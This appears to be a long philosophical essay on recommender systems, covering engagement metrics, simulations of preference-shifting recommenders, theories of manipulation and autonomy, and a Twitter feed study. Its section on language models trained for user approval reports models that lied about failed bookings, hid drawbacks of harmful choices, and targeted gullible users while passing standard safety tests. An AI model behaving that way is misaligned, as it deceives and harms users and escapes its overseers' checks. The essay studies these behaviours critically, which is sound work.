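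Companies can reply that they already do some of this. Many platforms survey their users about satisfaction, as Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge. X's weights count "not interested" taps against a post, and Netflix considers whether members will keep subscribing as well as what they watch tonight. These practices show that companies don't just count clicks, but not how much survey answers matter when they conflict with watch time. Long-term retention is also a coarse measure, since the woman in the example keeps the app whether its benefit to her is 10 or 1.

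What people say they want can be as misleading as what they do. A man might tell every survey that he wants more subtitled films but never play one. He may be describing the person he would like to be, or he may want the films but be too tired at ten in the evening to start one. In the second case, he would be grateful if a service suggested one on a Sunday afternoon. His viewing record and survey answers are the same in both cases.

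Guilt is just as hard to interpret. *The case against Meta* argues that if Reels, Instagram's short videos, were really interesting, people would come away satisfied instead of guilty, but people also feel guilty about worthwhile things such as afternoon naps. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that people's deliberate preferences are the ones that count. But someone who plans to spend every evening on self-improvement may be wrong about what is good for her, and half an hour watching videos of dancing dogs may be the best part of her day.

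Sen's criticism applies to surveys too, because people have motives for their answers as well as their choices. The guest who left the last apple would probably have told his host he didn't want it.

Sunstein's charge of paternalism is unfair if a company ranks by each user's own instructions, which she can change. It is fairer if the company surveys a small sample, finds that most people regret watching celebrity gossip, and demotes gossip for everyone, including users who enjoy it without regret. Asking each user about her own feed would avoid that problem, but the company would still have to decide what to do when she taps on the kind of clip she asked not to see.

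## The case that recommenders change what people want

A recommender may change what its users want. This worry is more radical than the objection that clicks are a poor measure, because critics who raise that objection usually take users' considered wants as given and ask whether the feed meets them. Suppose a recommender turned a woman who liked local news into one who liked outrage. If she then said in every survey that she was delighted with her feed, she would be telling the truth, so better surveys would not reveal the problem.

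Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the way for a system to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they already like to click on (quoted in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a forum post by zdgroff, 2021). It is easier to find things that a predictable user will click on, and Russell thinks that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. Software that learns from clicks would therefore learn to push people towards extremes. The consequences he lists include the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO.

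This argument contains three claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others:

- Rewarding clicks creates an incentive to change users, because changing them would bring in more clicks.
- Recommenders now in use have learned to act on that incentive.
- Users' preferences really do change.

A platform might change what its users want by accident, as a radio station does when it plays a song so often that listeners grow fond of it. Alternatively, changing what users want might be very profitable but too hard for any current recommender to learn.

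### How the incentive arises

Suppose a system shows a woman one item in each of ten rounds and earns a point whenever she clicks. She clicks on news with probability 0.6. She clicks on outrage with probability 0.5 at first, but with probability 0.9 once she has seen some. The expected number of clicks is:

$$\text{news every time} = 10 \times 0.6 = 6.0$$

$$\text{outrage every time} = 0.5 + 9 \times 0.9 = 8.6$$

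A system that looks one step ahead compares 0.6 with 0.5 and shows her news. One that plans all ten rounds shows her outrage, despite the slightly worse start. Planning two rounds would be enough, since outrage is already ahead by 1.4 to 1.2. The software only has to learn that showing outrage early leads to more clicks later, which doesn't require any concept of a preference.

The rise from 0.5 to 0.9 does not prove that the woman's wants have changed. As zdgroff points out, someone who discovers a new YouTube channel becomes more likely to click on its later videos, perhaps only because they now know the channel exists. Another forum user, Ozzie Gooen, replied that information and preference are hard to tell apart. Someone who watches many anarcho-capitalist videos and joins the movement has both learned things and come to want new things, and it would be hard to separate the two.

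### What simulated recommenders learned

Researchers have built simulations to see whether learning software finds such strategies. They wrote the rules for how recommendations change the simulated users, so the results show what the software does if people are changeable but don't measure how changeable real people are. The systems that plan ahead use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time.

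Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define user tampering as manipulating a user's opinions as part of a strategy to increase long-term engagement. They distinguish between tampering that a system could learn and tampering that it has learned. To identify learned tampering, they ask whether the system's recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect preferences.

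The simulated system recommended 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It trained on five users. The most left-wing user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on any other. Whenever a partisan user received an article from the opposing side, she became more likely to click on articles from her own side. This rule simplifies a finding about real social media users, that seeing a lot of opposing content can polarise them further.

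The system learned a three-stage strategy. With a left-wing user, it spent about a quarter of the session inferring her leanings. For the next quarter it mostly showed her right-wing articles, which she rarely clicked on but which pushed her further left. It spent the second half getting clicks on left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it mostly showed the centrist user what he already liked, because it had no way to polarise him. It used the same stages with partisan users it had not been trained on.

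The manipulation gained the system few extra clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude rule that picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever had done best, and it earned a similar number of clicks. They find this worrying because training kept arriving at the manipulative strategy even though a much milder one worked about as well. The result is also mildly reassuring, since it suggests that a company could forbid manipulation without losing much engagement.

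Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) found a larger trade-off in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Their simulation is closer to Russell's argument because users with certain preferences chose more predictably and so were easier to engage. The researchers compared a short-sighted system with one that planned ahead, then retrained the planning system with a penalty for shifting preferences. They judged the items users chose by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences users would have developed if the system had shown them random content.

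| Preferences used as the standard | Short-sighted | Planning | Planning with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| At the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random content | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The planning system earned the most engagement, but its users' choices had no value when judged by their original preferences. With the penalty, users' choices suited those preferences well, but engagement fell by 30 per cent. A company switching to the penalised system from a short-sighted one would lose about 8 per cent of its engagement.

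Companies cannot look up their users' preferences as Carroll and colleagues could, so the team repeated the exercise with a model that inferred preferences from records of what users saw and chose. The team still had to assume a rule linking preferences to choices. The penalty worked nearly as well with the inferred preferences, raising the sum of the three scores from 3.36 to 15.52. The team chose a setting in which a recommender could do better by shifting preferences, and acknowledges that some real settings may differ.

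### Why short-sighted systems can shift preferences too

The short-sighted system in this simulation drew users towards the same preferences as the planning system did, only less strongly. Stopping recommenders from planning ahead might therefore weaken the effect without removing it.

The example with news and outrage shows one way this can happen. Recommenders often try out items at random to learn how people respond. If a system that looks only one step ahead tries outrage in one round out of twenty, there is a 40 per cent chance that the woman will see some within ten rounds. After that, outrage beats news by 0.9 to 0.6 even in the next round alone, so the system keeps showing it. She ends up with the same feed, although changing her was never the system's objective.

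Competition between short-sighted systems can have a similar effect, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if a program would not learn to act on it however long it trained. They tested for such incentives with a game in which a program chose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lost the program half a point immediately but gained it one point in the next round. Programs that learned only from immediate points should defect, and almost all did.

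Krueger and colleagues then added a method that trains many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this method, large groups of programs often learned to cooperate. None of the programs looked ahead, but those that happened to cooperate tended to score higher when the method compared them, so it copied them. A company might do much the same by hand if it ran several versions of its feed for a month and kept the one with the best figures.

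In a toy model of a news site, where seeing an article always raised a reader's interest in similar ones, this selection method made predictions more accurate and made readers' interests drift faster and further. Readers who disliked what they saw used the site less, and after a few hundred rounds the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader. A site can therefore make its audience more predictable by driving some people away, without changing anyone's mind. One attempted fix moved each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it could not benefit from its own earlier moves. This largely solved the problem in the simple game but did not work well in the news site model.

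Planning further ahead can even prevent some harmful influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks today but teaches users to distrust the recommendations. A system that plans further ahead avoids the clickbait that a short-sighted one would show every time. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

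The same paper proves that longer planning creates other incentives. In a simple setting where a person can change once and never change back, a system that plans far enough ahead will always change her if she would then bring in more reward per round in the long run. The outrage example meets this condition, since the reward per round rises from 0.6 to 0.9. So a company cannot remove every incentive to influence users by choosing how far ahead its system plans.

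### Language models trained on user approval

A chatbot has more ways to win a user's approval than a recommender does, because it writes something new for each user instead of choosing among things that other people have made. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models, the software behind chatbots, to earn thumbs-up ratings from users simulated by other language models. They started with a small model that behaved safely in nearly all of their test conversations. After each batch of conversations, they trained it to give more of the kinds of reply that the simulated users liked and fewer of the kinds they disliked.

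Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one test, a ticket-booking tool failed, and users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, which they could not check. In another, users were considering something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this second test is unrealistic, but it comes closest to Russell's worry, because the model got higher ratings by changing what undecided people did.

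They also ran therapy-style conversations in which only 2 per cent of users would reward the model for encouraging things like drug use or violence. The model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else suitable advice. It identified them from background details that portrayed them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original, so a company relying on them would have missed the problem.

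Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Drawing up to three-quarters of the training data from safety examples did little to help. Having another model discard harmful conversations before training worked better, but the booking model then avoided bad ratings in a subtler way. It stopped lying and began to talk users out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

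These experiments involved no real people. Most of them also show a model exploiting weaknesses users already had rather than changing what users want. But the model learned to manipulate users in conversations of only one or two exchanges, so it did not need to plan far ahead.

### Whether real platforms act on the incentive

zdgroff accepts that a sophisticated enough system would change its users, but doubted in 2021 that existing ones did. Making a person more predictable is hard. Any gain would probably be tiny compared with random variation in her behaviour and with what the system earns by showing her things she already likes to click on.

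In the comments, a user called reallyeli offered a simpler explanation for extreme political content in feeds: people click on it straight away. A system that maximises clicks would then show it whether or not it changed anyone. The content might still radicalise people, who would then click on more of it, but the radicalisation would be a side effect.

One could distinguish these explanations by giving a system a choice between two items, as reallyeli suggested. One item attracts many clicks now, while the other attracts fewer but polarises the people who click. If Russell is right about how these systems behave, a system should sometimes give up clicks now to make the user more predictable later, as the one built by Kasirzadeh and Evans did. If the simpler explanation is right, it should choose the item that attracts more clicks now. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that no one had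 yet measured how much recommenders manipulate people's preferences in practice.

The available evidence about companies' software does not settle whether recommenders plan ahead. The ranking formula that X published scores each post by the responses it is likely to get from the current viewing, without considering effects on later ones. Other companies have experimented with planning. YouTube and Meta have led work on reinforcement learning for recommendations, and a commenter on zdgroff's post said that Facebook had tried it for deciding when to send notifications. Whether users change at all is a separate question, which field experiments on political opinions and tastes can test directly.

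### Which changes are bad

Even if a feed did change what someone wants, the change might be good for them. A person who comes to love opera through a music app, for example, is probably glad of it. Calling a change harmful requires a standard to compare it with, and each standard that researchers have proposed has problems.

A person's earlier self seems a natural judge of a system's influence because the system has not yet affected it, but relying on that judgment can also keep people in harmful patterns. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if a system turned him into a believer. His earlier self would rightly object. They also imagine Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns when he starts using a therapy chatbot. A chatbot that kept following his initial preferences would keep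 encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

A system that acts on people's earlier preferences may still change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that acted on his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

Suppose the later self judges the change instead. Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Soothing her worries about her health turns out to satisfy her more than holding her to her plan, so the assistant does that, and she ends up eating fast food without guilt. The later Alice is perfectly happy, though the original Alice would have been horrified. This standard would excuse almost any change, as long as the system changes the person enough that she approves of it.

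A third approach is to ask how her preferences would have developed without the recommender. This allows for the ordinary ways people change, but some people use software because they want to change more than they would on their own. A girl who would have given up on maths by spring, but comes to enjoy it through a tutoring app, has moved a long way from that baseline. It is also unclear what "without the recommender" would mean on a site with millions of videos, since the site has to show some of them first.

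Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare a user with someone who could take in everything on offer and choose freely. Because that is impractical, they used random content in their simulation instead. Random selection removes the recommender's influence but not the catalogue's. If most videos on a site are celebrity gossip, random selection might give a user a taste for gossip, and a system that led her to documentaries would look suspicious by comparison.

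In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues also consider a much stricter rule, under which every self that the person could become must find the system at least as good as having no system. This would prevent much harm, but often the only system that passes is one that does nothing. For example, Bob wants the videos if he believes in conspiracies, but would object to every one if he didn't. The paper compares eight standards and concludes that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

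Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They measure the gap at each time *t* between the preferences a person would be likely to have with the system and those she would be likely to have under some baseline. The baseline might be minimal intervention or, for an educational app, a human tutor. The system must keep within two limits:

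$$\sum_t \text{gap}_t \le B \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{gap}_t \le \delta \ \text{ at every } t$$

*B* is a budget for the total influence over the whole period, and δ is the largest gap allowed at any one time.

Suppose the gap is how many extra percentage points of her viewing time a woman wants to spend on politics, measured weekly, with a budget of 30 and a maximum gap of 5. If a feed raises her appetite for politics by one more point each week, it exceeds the maximum in week six. A single one-point rise that lasts exceeds the budget in week 31, even if she is pleased with the change. Kanwal and Tran describe the maximum as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits only the size of the gap, so a system could raise her appetite by the full five points in the first week.

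Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the proposal also depends heavily on the baseline. If a man would gamble more every month without intervention, an app that helped him stop would quickly use up its budget, while one that left him alone would use none of it. They combine the limits with other conditions, including that the person endorse the outcome at the end, but the final Alice would endorse hers too.

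Bob's story shows why a formula may not be enough. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems sinister or welcome, depending on the story attached to it. If the conspiracy videos were instead a course of study that Bob dreads at first and later values, every number could stay the same. The numbers don't measure how he came to change his mind or whether he had good reasons to.

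## The case that the wrong lies in hidden influence and control

Some critics think a feed can wrong its users, even if it is accurate and pleases them, by steering them in ways they cannot see or contest. Imagine a husband who secretly manages his wife's week. He deletes invitations she would regret accepting and arranges for her to run into people who will do her good. Suppose he always judges correctly and never changes what she wants. When she found out, she would still have a complaint, because he had steered her without her knowledge or any chance to object.

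Philosophers disagree about what the complaint is. It could be the secrecy, the wife's loss of say over which of her wants she acts on, or the fact that her husband has such power at all. Four ordinary cases bring out the differences:

- A friend tells a reader that she would love a certain novel and explains why. She reads it.
- A music service slips jazz into a listener's mix now and then. He comes to love jazz and is glad of it.
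- A student opens her feed for ten minutes and scrolls for an hour longer than she intended.
- A driver follows his navigation app down a side street without knowing why the app chose it.

### Influence that people cannot see

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily discover it even if she tried, so she finds out afterwards, if at all. This secrecy separates manipulation from persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and from coercion, which openly removes acceptable alternatives.

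The weakness may be one that most people share, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or it may be personal. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt stressed, anxious or like failures. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements at them.

Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation, even when well meant, always harms autonomy because it leads people to act for reasons they have not endorsed, and sometimes towards ends they have not chosen. If someone secretly steers a man into eating better, he becomes healthier but no longer understands his own behaviour. They accept that a large enough benefit, such as saving a life, can outweigh the harm.

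On this definition, the friend did nothing wrong, because she gave reasons that the reader could weigh. The navigation app is also acceptable. The driver doesn't know why he is on a side street, but the app isn't exploiting any weakness. It would be if a burger chain paid the app's maker to send him past its restaurants when he is usually hungry. The music service is acceptable too, unless it chose its moments in a similar way. If it did, the listener's gladness would not excuse it.

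Whether the definition fits the student's case depends on facts she would find hard to discover. It fits if the system has learned that she can't put her phone down after a bad day and the company uses this to keep her watching, but not if she kept watching simply because the clips were good. Benn and Lazar (2021) note in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* that experiments have shown companies could tailor messages to each person's susceptibilities, but that there is little public information about how many do.

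Covertness also seems too narrow a test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that people commonly call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, even though they are hard to miss. An app that reminds the student every evening that her friends are waiting is nagging her openly. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are usually failed attempts at concealment. But that doesn't fit the encyclopedia's example of a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone, since he wants them to know exactly what he is after. Susser and colleagues' definition covers an important kind of manipulation, but probably not the only kind.

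The legal scholar Karen Yeung is more concerned with how closely software can follow a person. In *'Hypernudge'* (2016), she compares a speed hump with Google Maps. Neither forces a driver to do anything, but the hump treats every vehicle alike, including ambulances, while the app tracks each car and recalculates when its driver ignores a turn. She calls this kind of software, which one company can use on millions of people at once, a hypernudge. It continually rearranges a person's choices in response to what she does, what is happening around her and what the rest of the population is doing.

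Sunstein also uses the navigation device as an example, but he draws the opposite conclusion from Yeung and treats it as a model of good steering. The difference lies in who sets the goal. The driver chose the destination, while Yeung worries about systems that guide people towards whatever their designers prefer. The music service, the feed and the navigation app all use hypernudges as she describes them. The word therefore describes a technique, and whether a particular use is legitimate depends on its purpose and on whether users have really authorised it.

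Yeung doubts that accepting the terms and conditions is enough. She cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person comes across online would take 244 hours a year. She also argues that consent to data sharing doesn't cover deception. Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 people to see whether emotions spread between users, and said they had consented by accepting its terms of service. Users could hardly have expected this when they signed up, and Yeung doubts that Facebook had foreseen it either.

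A more explicit notice might help, but it could also weaken the influence it discloses. Yeung imagines a cafeteria with a sign explaining that the healthy food is at the front because diners are more likely to take what they see first. Diners who read the sign might well choose something else. A company that relies on such influence therefore has a reason to keep its notices vague.

### Wants that people can call their own

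In a 1971 essay, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are about other desires, such as wanting not to want one. An unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. When he takes the drug anyway, Frankfurt describes him as a "passive bystander" to the forces that move him. Many philosophers have built accounts of autonomy on the idea that people govern themselves when they act on desires they endorse.

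The student is a mild case of Frankfurt's unwilling addict. She wants to see the next clip, but she also wants not to act on that desire. She would have the same problem if the company showed her its ranking formula, so on Frankfurt's account something is wrong even if nothing is hidden. The jazz listener is glad to love jazz, which makes the taste his own. The reader and the driver are also doing what they want, for motives they accept.

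Frankfurt's test ignores where a desire came from, which is a well-known gap. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, observe that accounts like this usually lead to awkward verdicts about manipulated people. The student would count as autonomous under the test if an effective enough feed could make her approve of scrolling, much as Carroll's Alice came to eat fast food without guilt.

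Bonicalzi and colleagues compare these accounts with others that say an autonomous person grasps the relevant reasons and responds to them. A driver who would turn round on seeing a flooded road is autonomous in this sense, but a student who knows she has an exam at nine and still scrolls past midnight is not, even if she has come to approve of her habits. It is hard to draw a non-arbitrary line between influences that undermine someone's responsiveness to reasons and ordinary causes of what people do.

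The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster examined where preferences come from in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable in which a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He defined an adaptive preference as a want that has adjusted to what is available without the person noticing. He distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want less, and from learning through experience. One way to tell an adaptive preference from a learned one is to widen the options again, because the adaptive preference tends to fade while one that came from trying both options tends to survive.

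Suppose the music service plays jazz because jazz is cheap to license, and rarely plays the folk songs the listener used to love. If he would go back to folk once it was on offer, his love of jazz was partly resignation. If he would keep playing jazz with everything available, he has discovered a new taste. He is equally happy in both cases, so we couldn't tell which is true by asking whether he is satisfied.

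The student's preferences have not adapted, since she still wishes she had stopped. If a year later she no longer minded and had decided that sleep was overrated, that would be the warning sign. The change would be an improvement by Frankfurt's test, because her desires would then agree.

### What a feed can tell people about themselves

The philosopher Étienne Brown takes Frankfurt's idea further. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, asks whether recommenders help or hinder people in being authentic, or true to themselves. The argument runs roughly as follows:

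1. Authenticity depends partly on acting on desires one endorses, and partly on understanding oneself well enough to know or form those desires.
2. Social media feeds rank posts mainly by users' behaviour.
3. Behaviour is a poor guide to the desires people endorse, so these feeds tend to frustrate them.
4. A feed can also teach a user about herself by showing her whom she resembles, but it may mislead her if she doesn't know why she is seeing what she sees.
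5. So people would be better able to be themselves if they could control their feeds and get explanations of them.

Brown supports the third premise with Sen's point that choices do not reveal motives. For example, a man may linger on a video only because his wife has started talking to him. Brown also cites an experiment on smartphone use in which 78 per cent of participants set themselves binding time limits and kept using them until the experiment ended, which suggests that many people want help resisting their habits.

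But a signal that carries little information about what people endorse will not always conflict with it. To show that feeds frustrate those desires "by design", Brown would need evidence that what people watch often conflicts with what they endorse. The time limits show that people use their phones more than they would like, but that could happen whatever order their feeds were in.

The fourth premise is the weakest, especially its claim that a feed can teach people about themselves. Brown says that many users report feeling "seen" by their feeds, but the paper tells only one real person's story. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. The philosopher Casey Doyle argues that people who defer to algorithms about their own minds stop making up their minds for themselves.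 Brown has a good answer, which is that the suggestions raised a question for House but she answered it herself, without deferring to the algorithms.

The claim that feeds can mislead people has better support. Brown cites studies that found users often form inaccurate theories of how their feeds work. To illustrate the danger, Brown invents Farah, a progressive Muslim living in Whitechapel, a London neighbourhood with many Muslim residents. She sees posts aimed at conservative Muslim women, concludes that she must behave like one, and pulls away from her relatives. The posts were actually selected based on her location, and an explanation would have prevented her mistake.

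Explanations would help less where the feed has contributed to the behaviour they describe. Suppose a man lingers on two clips about burnout, gets fifty more and watches those too. The app could then accurately report that he watches what burnt-out people watch. He might think this reveals something about him, when it largely reflects what the app showed him.

Control and self-discovery can also conflict. If House had chosen every playlist herself, she might never have found the one that set her thinking. Brown suggests systems could keep grouping similar users but tell them about the groups, for instance by asking a user whether she wants more of something popular with a community she seems to resemble.

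On the four cases, Brown's first condition gives the same results as Frankfurt's account. The second condition explains why it matters more to know the reasons for some recommendations than for others. A friend who says "you would like this novel because you always side with the villain" tells the reader something about herself. The listener might likewise learn something about himself from finding out why he got jazz, but the driver would learn only that there was a queue on the high street.

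### Power without a check

In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argued that freedom means not being subject to someone else's unchecked power to interfere, so people can be unfree even if nobody ever interferes with them. A slave with a kindly master may do as he likes, but only because the master happens to permit it. Pettit calls the slave's condition domination.

On this view, how the student's evening went is irrelevant, and so is the jazz listener's gladness. The company could retune the student's feed tomorrow without asking her, even if she had put her phone down on time. The reader's friend has no such power, since the reader can ignore the advice or argue with it. The makers of navigation apps have some power, because a driver who never learns why he got a route couldn't tell if they began choosing routes for their own benefit. But he can check a rival map,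 and the listener can switch services, so domination in these cases seems slight. It is much more serious for a musician whose income depends on whether the service suggests her songs.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, develops a political account of such power. *Lecture I* (Lazar, 2024) describes social networks, online shops, search engines and music services as "algorithmic intermediaries", go-betweens that carry and reshape people's dealings with one another. Human go-betweens have always had this power, as Iago did in *Othello*, but a platform has it over billions of relationships at once. Mark Zuckerberg could decide to change Facebook's feed to reduce the spread of polarising posts, whereas nobody can simply decide to rewrite language or custom, which also shape billions of lives.

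Lazar does not adopt Pettit's ideal, because he thinks removing every possibility of domination is neither feasible nor desirable. He relies instead on the values of protection from wrongful interference and the risk of it, relations between people as equals, and a community's control over the terms on which it lives. He does not want to abolish platforms' power, because users also harass and deceive one another, and somebody has to set and enforce rules against that.

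So Lazar asks what would justify the power, and divides the question into what the power is used for, how it is used, and who uses it. A feed full of excellent posts might pass the first test, but it would still fail the second if users could not learn the rules or challenge a decision, and the third if the people subject to the rules had never authorised the company to make them. His example is the Oversight Board that Facebook created to review its decisions about content. He finds many of the board's rulings reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but its authority comes only from Facebook's decision to set it up.

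Lazar also points out that laws have to be public to work, because people can't follow rules they don't know, and that people can break them in protest. Rules built into software need not be public or breakable. In one of its virtual worlds, Meta made avatars unable to get close enough to grope each other, instead of forbidding users to do it. Few people would object to that rule, but a company could impose a much worse one in the same way, and users might never notice.

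Defenders may reply that users consent and can leave. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power* reports Lazar's answer that these systems are now so central to daily life that most people can't reasonably avoid them, and that each person's decision to take part also affects others. His answer is convincing for the largest social networks and search engines, but less so for a small music service, which hardly needs a democratic mandate to recommend songs.

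It is also unclear whether the account covers the driver. A route planner doesn't carry messages between people, though it does affect how drivers share the roads.

### Where the verdicts differ

| Account | Friend's advice | Jazz listener | Extra hour of scrolling | Unexplained route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Fine | Fine, unless the service exploits a weakness | Wrong if the company covertly exploits a weakness | Fine |
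| Hypernudge (Yeung) | Does not apply | Needs real consent | Needs real consent | Less worrying, as the driver set the goal |
| Endorsed desires (Frankfurt) | Fine | Fine | A failure of self-government | Fine |
| Adaptive preferences (Elster) | Fine | Suspect if the taste would fade with wider choice | No adaptation until she stops minding | Fine |
| Authenticity (Brown) | Fine, and better with reasons | Fine, and better with an explanation | A failure of self-government | Fine |
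| Unchecked power (Pettit) | Fine | Slight domination | Domination, even if she had stopped on time | Slight domination |
| Governing power (Lazar) | Does not apply | Needs fair procedures and authority | Needs fair procedures and authority | Unclear |

The disagreement over the student affects which remedies would help her. If her trouble is that she acts on a desire she rejects, a time limit she sets herself could solve it, but the limit would not reduce the company's power over what she sees in the time she still allows herself. If the company is covertly exploiting her bad days, telling her so might help, though the unwilling addict knows what is happening to him and still takes the drug.

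Frankfurt's account seems the most useful for the student, because she can apply it without knowing anything about the software. It is the least useful for the listener, because his case depends entirely on how he acquired his taste. Pettit's and Lazar's accounts are strongest when people would lose a lot by leaving, but are of little use in judging whether anyone spent the evening well.

### Replies from defenders

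Even if some order is inevitable, that does not excuse choosing an order because it exploits people. This is a reply to defenders who repeat Sunstein's point that some influence is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the reply with a crowded underground train. A passenger on his way to a job interview cannot avoid bumping into people, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Susser and colleagues add that people can usually notice ordinary influences and allow for them, which is why they don't feel manipulated all day.

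The objection does rule out measuring recommenders against an idealised self that no outside influence can reach, a standard that the reader with the well-informed friend would also fail. Bonicalzi and colleagues warn against this standard because psychologists have found that people's choices depend heavily on context.

Another reply is that recommendations can strengthen self-government, since people are freer to act on their own goals when a tool does the sorting. Even manipulation might strengthen it, as in the encyclopedia's example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner, is tempted to go back, and stays away because a friend manipulates her. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue against Susser and colleagues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that online manipulation reduces autonomy needs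 to test that claim.

They are right that a sneaky countdown clock on a shopping site does not show that the shopper has lost control of her life. But one can still object to the clock because it interfered with her decision about that purchase. The woman's friend may have increased her autonomy overall while reducing it that evening, and an open conversation would have been better if it had worked. The student could likewise welcome an app that she had set to lock at eleven. If the company secretly slowed her feed at eleven for her own good, she would get the same sleep but have the same complaint as the wife.

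Defenders can also say that manipulation requires intention, and that ranking software has none because it only multiplies probabilities by weights. This is a serious problem for Susser and colleagues' definition, but part of the answer is that people choose the weights. If a company's staff know that a change works mainly by keeping people from stopping when they want to, and they release it for that reason, their intention is enough to meet the requirement.

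The harder case is influence that nobody knows about. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a language model learned to single out gullible users although no one had told it to. Michael Klenk's account of manipulation in *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless* (2021) would cover this. As the encyclopedia summarises his view, a manipulator influences someone without caring whether the method shows her any reason to do what he wants. A company that optimises for watch time alone, and never checks why people keep watching, is careless in this sense. A navigation app that looks for the fastest route is not, because speed is the driver's own reason for taking it. But Klenk's account may cover too much, since the composer of a catchy advertising jingle may not care about anyone's reasons either.

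The other accounts do not depend on anyone's intentions. The student fails to act on the desire she endorses, whatever anyone intended the feed to do, and a company has unchecked power even if it never thinks about using it. Lazar goes further and argues that some AI systems exercise power themselves when they make decisions about people that their designers could neither foresee nor control. He does not think this makes the software morally responsible, and the people who deploy it still have to justify letting it decide.

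## Would people, on reflection, choose what their feeds show them?

Defenders of recommender systems take heavy use as a sign that people value their feeds, while critics of engagement ranking say people often watch things they would not have chosen. Knowing what people would choose on reflection would settle the argument, but that is hard to measure. Researchers have instead asked people to rate individual posts, let them limit their own future use, and measured how much they would pay to leave an app or shut it down. The results suggest that people would keep most of what their feeds show them, but would want fewer angry political posts and would stop scrolling sooner.

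### How Twitter users rated their own feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter (now X) at least a few times a week. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each participant and covered the page so that she could not read them yet. At the same time, they collected the ten newest tweets from accounts she followed.

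She then saw all the tweets, mixed together in random order. For each one, she reported the author's emotions and her own, whether the tweet was political, and whether she wanted to see tweets like it when she used Twitter. Some people took part up to four times, for a total of 1,730 sets of answers.

The percentages below come from an earlier version of the paper, and the average ratings come from Milli and colleagues' 2023 preprint. A rating of 1 means the user wanted to see such tweets, 0 means they were indifferent, and −1 means they did not want to see them.

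| | Chronological | Engagement ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Political tweets expressing anger | 52% | 62% |
| Political tweets hostile to the author's opponents | 38% | 46% |
| Average rating, all tweets | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Average rating, political tweets | 0.52 | 0.47 |

People mostly wanted what both feeds offered, and liked the ranked one very slightly more overall. But they liked its political tweets less, and those tweets were also angrier. The average gap between a user's ratings of the two sets of political tweets was 0.065, a modest loss equivalent to six or seven tweets in every hundred moving from "yes" to "indifferent". Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, but the extra time came with almost no extra approval, which is a problem for anyone who treats time as a measure of value.

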